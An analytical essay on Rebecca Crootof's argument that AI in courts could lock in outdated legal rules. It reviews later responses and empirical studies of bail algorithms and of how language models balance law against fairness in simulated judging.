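Arthur's model best describes dependence on a supplier, which Crootof hardly discusses. She objects that profit-seeking companies often decide what to build into the software, but she doesn't argue that courts would be unable to switch suppliers.

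Most of Crootof's argument concerns legal rules and the procedures for applying them, and that part depends little on path dependence. A rule may persist because few people can see it, because the program doesn't update itself, and because judges rarely override it. This could happen in a single court, even if no other court had bought the program. Without path dependence, Crootof would lose some support for her claim that courts must act before designs settle, but the rest of her argument would remain.

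Path dependence matters most to the claim that AI might lock in a view of what judging is for, which Crootof only suggests. She expects AI to encourage people to value codified justice, the standardised application of rules. She also quotes Re and Solow-Niederman's prediction that AI's affinity with codified justice will speed AI's adoption. Together, these effects form a loop in which using AI changes what people want from courts, and those new expectations lead to more use of AI. This loop is a form of increasing returns, and no rival seller stands to profit from interrupting it.

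Schröter's *Pfadabhängigkeit und Recht* (2024), a German study of path dependence and law, gives some support for applying the theory to something as intangible as expectations. It proposes an account of how informal structures arise within the law, and a shared understanding of a judge's job could be one of them. Crootof mentions changing values mainly as a reason why judges might stop questioning the software, and she doesn't consider how hard it would be to change those values back. Replacing a generation of judges who took the job because they liked applying rules would take much longer than replacing a program when its contract ends, and the public might no longer want any other kind of judge.

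## How have later writers on AI governance used and answered the argument?

Few writers on AI governance have taken up Crootof's argument by name. The fullest response is Christoph Winter's *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (2022), a book chapter that the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, hosts on its website. Winter compares human judges with AI on equal treatment, transparency and judicial independence. Among the problems he leaves to future research is the risk that algorithms give laws "a new kind of permanency", and a note credits Crootof with the name "technological-legal lock-in". He doesn't analyse the risk. (He also repeats the mistaken story about Estonia.)

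His own long-term worry is that AI judges would shift power from courts to legislatures. He expects the public to see them as less legitimate than human judges, which would encourage legislatures to write more detailed rules and leave courts less discretion. Common-law judges would then make fewer small revisions to the law between statutes, a loss that Crootof also worries about.

### Can AI detect new norms better than judges?

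Winter disputes one premise of the lock-in argument, Crootof's claim that human judges are "uniquely able to oversee legal evolution" because they are sensitive to changing social norms. He argues that AI may be better at detecting such changes. A judge learns about society from a limited selection of news and acquaintances, and tends to notice whatever confirms existing beliefs. A program could learn from far more sources, and more varied ones. He adds in a note that this assumes bias is easier to keep out of a system's design and data than to remove from judges.

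Crootof and Winter could both be right, because they are discussing different systems. Crootof meant those of 2019. Winter makes his point while discussing "advanced artificial judicial intelligence", which would match or surpass people in everything relevant to judging and which he says goes well beyond the technology of his time.

Winter has the better argument, but only on the question of how to detect public attitudes. Judges are a small and unusual group, and a good opinion poll would probably measure those attitudes better than they do, even without AI. In the invented loan court, a poll could show, years before any judge said so, that most people consider 25% interest excessive.

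Some judges and scholars already hope to use language models in a similar way. Pruss and Allen's *Against AI Jurisprudence* describes and rejects the idea that models can supply empirical evidence of how the public understands a legal text. One federal appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. But a model's picture of public attitudes can go out of date, because it comes largely from text written before its training ended.

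Crootof also argues that judges both detect norms and strengthen them through the reasons they give. Suppose a judge refuses to enforce a loan at 25% interest and explains that the lender took advantage of someone who had nowhere else to borrow. Other judges can adopt that reason, lenders can attack it, and both can ask how far it extends, for example to a business that turned down cheaper offers. A poll showing that 70% of people dislike the loan gives them much less to argue about.

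AI might also be able to supply the reasons, since language models write fluent opinions. But Eric Posner, a law professor at Chicago, said in an April 2026 lecture that the reasons the models give may not be what drives their decisions. Winter has the same doubt about human judges, who may rationalise a decision after reaching it. This problem may not matter much for the growth of norms, since a reason can persuade people regardless of what produced it.

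A greater difficulty is that people might not bother to argue back. Winter discusses the legal scholar A. C. Michaels's prediction that AI judges would shrink the community of lawyers and academics who pay attention to the law. People have little incentive to construct a good legal argument if it can't affect the result. Winter answers that public attention might move from unusual cases to general rules, which he would welcome. That may suit a system built on statutes, but in the common law, new general rules often begin with unusual cases.

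Courts also should not always follow prevailing norms. Winter himself values independent courts as protection against the "tyranny of the majority". A program that accurately tracked majority opinion might have kept enforcing the racial covenants that the Supreme Court struck down in 1948.

### Easy to reprogram, hard to agree on

Winter raises a question close to lock-in when he asks whether a bail algorithm would fall behind human judges if they gradually became less discriminatory. He thinks it needn't, because people can instruct an algorithm to produce whatever outcome they consider desirable. He cites a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues as evidence.

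They trained an algorithm on a dataset of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. It used information that judges also had, such as the current charge and the defendant's record, to predict who would miss a court date or be arrested again. The researchers then tested it on more than 100,000 other cases and simulated what would have happened if it had decided whom to release. They could set different aims for it, with these results by Winter's account:

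| Aim | Simulated result compared with the judges |
|---|---|
| Jail the same share of defendants | 14.4–24.7% fewer missed court dates and re-arrests |
| Jail the same share, with equal release rates for all races | 23% fewer missed court dates and re-arrests |
| Allow the same rate of missed court dates and re-arrests | 18.5–41.9% fewer people jailed |

In one simulation that held missed court dates and re-arrests at the judges' level, 40.8% fewer African Americans and 44.6% fewer Hispanics were jailed. Equalising release rates lowered the largest reduction in the first row only slightly, from 24.7% to 23%.

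The study supports Winter's technical point. Predicting risk is a separate task from deciding what to do about it, so a court could change its aims without collecting new data. But the cases are now more than a decade old, and the algorithm was never used to release anyone. Researchers also cannot observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

The study is much weaker evidence that a court would change the aims. In 2022, Winter wrote that AI capable of improving on equal treatment already existed but that nobody had adopted it. On paper, the algorithm would have meant less crime or fewer people in jail, with smaller racial disparities, so the obstacle can't have been that it was hard to program. This fits Crootof's view that the institutions around code can be rigid even when the code is easy to edit. It also counts against her argument, because those institutions resisted change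 before they had the software.

Winter also argues that algorithms make trade-offs easier to see. Officials could publish how many more people they would have to jail to prevent a given number of crimes, and voters could judge the choice. If officials do publish this, it partly answers Crootof's worry that software hides the rules. But Winter acknowledges that COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool used in more than 20 American jurisdictions, is a trade secret.

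Making a trade-off visible could discourage people from changing it. An official who lowers the jailing rate would have to defend a published forecast of additional crimes. Winter notes that elected politicians have reasons to be obscure, and quotes Horst Seehofer, a German interior minister, as saying that "you have to make laws complicated". Seehofer later said he had been slightly ironic. Officials do change such trade-offs where one body has clear authority, as when Virginia raised the cutoff for its sentencing tool statewide.

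### How do language models balance law and fairness?

The bail algorithm could only predict a risk from a fixed set of facts. Language models can read a statute and a description of a dispute and then recommend a decision, which is much closer to the work Crootof thought AI could not do.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. They collected about 50,000 decisions on short written cases across six experiments. People balanced the legal rule against the fairness of the result, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice.

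Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. They became somewhat less rigid when told to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict a judge's decision instead of deciding the case themselves, but they remained far more rigid than people, and their answers varied much less.

Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes a similar pattern that Katz found in contracts. When the other party to a contract faced hardship, people sometimes waived their rights or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and its answers treated strict enforcement as morally as well as legally correct. This suggests that borrowers in the loan court could face strict enforcement even in cases of hardship.

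All three models are old by now. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two from 2025. In October 2026, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, published a test of newer ones on real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers and law professors wrote up the judgment the court had reached, along with two bad alternatives. One applied the statute rigidly, whatever the circumstances, and the other relied on unsupported legal grounds. The researchers gave each model the evidence, the relevant statutes and comparable precedents, and then measured which of the three judgments its outcome was closest to. These are the results for 128 cases, converted from percentages:

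| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The first four are commercial models, and together they came closest to the court's judgment about 90% of the time. In 39 of the 53 cases where they missed, they erred towards rigidity. For Gemini alone the split was 7 to 5, which could easily be chance. The last three are models whose weights anyone can download, and they mostly erred in the other direction.

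These results look much better for AI than those of Katz and Zamir, but the two studies don't contradict each other. In criminal law, courts must often consider the circumstances when they choose a sentence, so a model can be lenient while following the law. Katz and Zamir studied cases in which law and fairness conflict. Some of the criminal cases may also have been in the newer models' training data, since the recordings were public, although the researchers changed the participants' names and withheld the outcomes.

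The more important limit for lock-in is that Tu and colleagues scored the models on agreement with what courts had already decided. A model that perfectly reproduced the sentences courts gave in the 1990s would get full marks on cases from that decade. The test doesn't measure whether the model would help a court depart from those sentences.

### What if the court can just give the model the new precedent?

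A language model can read a rule when it handles a case. If an appeals court decides that interest above 20% is excessive, someone at the loan court can add that ruling to the documents the model reads, and the model can apply it to the next claim. Nobody has to edit a program or retrain the model. This seriously weakens two steps of the 2019 argument: that software makes rules expensive to revise, and that a trained model stays the same until someone pays for an update.

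Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested whether GPT-4o follows precedent by repeating an experiment that earlier researchers had conducted on 31 federal judges. In a simulated war crimes appeal, they varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not, although it had marginally influenced the human judges.

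This seems to conflict with Katz and Zamir's finding that precedents changed little, especially as both studies used GPT-4o. One possible explanation is that the precedent in the war crimes case gave the model the relevant law, while Katz and Zamir were testing whether precedents changed how models balance law against justice. If so, it is much easier to give a model a new rule than to change how it strikes that balance.

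Tu and colleagues built a system around the Qwen model that checks each element of the offence and supplies lessons from earlier cases. Without changing the model itself, the system raised the number of outcomes closest to the court's judgment from 70 to 109 out of 128. When the researchers removed the lessons about circumstances, the remaining mistakes shifted towards rigidity. A court could therefore make its AI more flexible by adding such lessons. But the lessons record what courts have done in comparable circumstances, so they are better suited to passing on established practice than to changing it.

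The court would also depend on whoever maintains the material. If nobody removes an overruled decision, the model may go on applying it, and a judge reading a well-written recommendation may not notice. An instruction written in the first week, such as "apply the statute strictly", could stay in place for years. These problems take little work to fix, but somebody has to be responsible for fixing them.

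The appeals court can set a new precedent on loans above 20% only after a judge refuses to enforce one or a borrower loses and appeals. Until then, the model has only the old rule and will probably recommend enforcement. Language models could therefore make it less likely that anyone starts a change in the law, even if they could spread one through the courts within a day of the ruling.

Disagreement among judges is unfair to borrowers, since two people with identical loans can get different results. Katz and Zamir regard greater consistency as generally good, though they also discuss its drawbacks. One drawback is that the common law needs some inconsistency to develop. The 60 overrides in the loan court make results less uniform, but they are also the decisions that might persuade an appeals court to reconsider the rule. There might be fewer of them if every judge consulted the same model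 before deciding.

Language models make a legal rule easier to replace, but they may do more than older software to entrench a particular view of what judging is for. In his lecture, Posner said that law students also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. He attributed the models' formalism to their training on the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, which leaves out much of what influences judges.

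This influence doesn't depend on a court buying a system. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner cited surveys finding that most federal judges already use AI tools in some capacity. Crootof's remedies, such as planned obsolescence and a budget for updates, suit software that a court controls. A judge who consults a commercial chatbot gets a new model whenever the company releases one. The advice might then change without any court deciding that it should, a problem that is in some ways the opposite of lock-in.

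### From the judge to the whole system

Crootof returned to hybrid decision-making in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), which she wrote with the law professors Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. The article covers medicine, weapons and many other fields besides courts. It cites the 2019 essay in a long note on earlier scholarship.

Crootof and her two co-authors warn against the "MABA-MABA trap". The name stands for "men are better at" and "machines are better at", a way of dividing work that goes back to a list Paul Fitts made for air traffic control in 1951. Policymakers fall into the trap when they try to fix a weakness in an algorithm by adding a person. By one count, more than forty government policies in the United States require human involvement in algorithmic decisions. But a person and a machine together create problems that neither has alone, so Crootof and her colleagues want governments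 to regulate the whole system. They draw on the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

The later article asks policymakers to decide what the human is there to do, and describes nine kinds of role, such as correcting the machine, taking responsibility or slowing the process down. This makes the 2019 essay's call for judges to keep bringing in new norms a little more concrete.

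The role determines what the person needs. A judge meant to catch errors should see the cases that look wrong. A judge meant to update the law also needs to see cases that look ordinary, because an outdated rule produces many of them, and needs time to write reasons and someone who will act on them. The list has no separate role for bringing new norms into the law. The closest is "situational correction", in which a person adjusts the result to the circumstances of a case, but this can leave the rule unchanged.

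The article also contains a good counterexample to lock-in. Crootof and colleagues describe mandatory sentencing laws as a rudimentary algorithm, meant to stop judges from sentencing capriciously. Over time, case law gave judges back much of their discretion, so courts can evidently escape even a rigid procedure that lawmakers designed to restrain them. It helped that the rules were public and that defendants could challenge them before a judge. Someone sentenced with the help of a secret program would find it harder to bring such a challenge. They also imagine laws that require judges to use algorithms in sentencing or in setting damages, though they say they wouldn't endorse them. Such laws could make it illegal for a judge to ignore the software.

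Beyond Winter's chapter and Crootof's own later work, it's hard to find the essay's direct influence on AI governance. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the study of how to design AI systems that follow legal rules and methods, a field where one might expect that influence. Its reference list includes *Humans in the Loop* and two articles from the Columbia Law Review's November 2019 issue, but not "Cyborg Justice".

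They nevertheless raise a related concern, arguing that AI systems that "never resist law or contest entrenched interpretations of law" would create new and perhaps harder problems. They also worry about a circular process in which AI helps write the law that is supposed to govern it. They suggest that people should keep the ability to make consequential legal decisions, citing *Humans in the Loop*.

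Kolt and colleagues recommend law as a guide for AI partly because it has established ways of adapting to new conditions. Crootof's argument therefore applies beyond the courts she wrote about. If software in the courts slowed that adaptation, AI systems designed to obey the law would apply the same outdated rules in contracts, hiring and lending, where most disputes never reach a judge.
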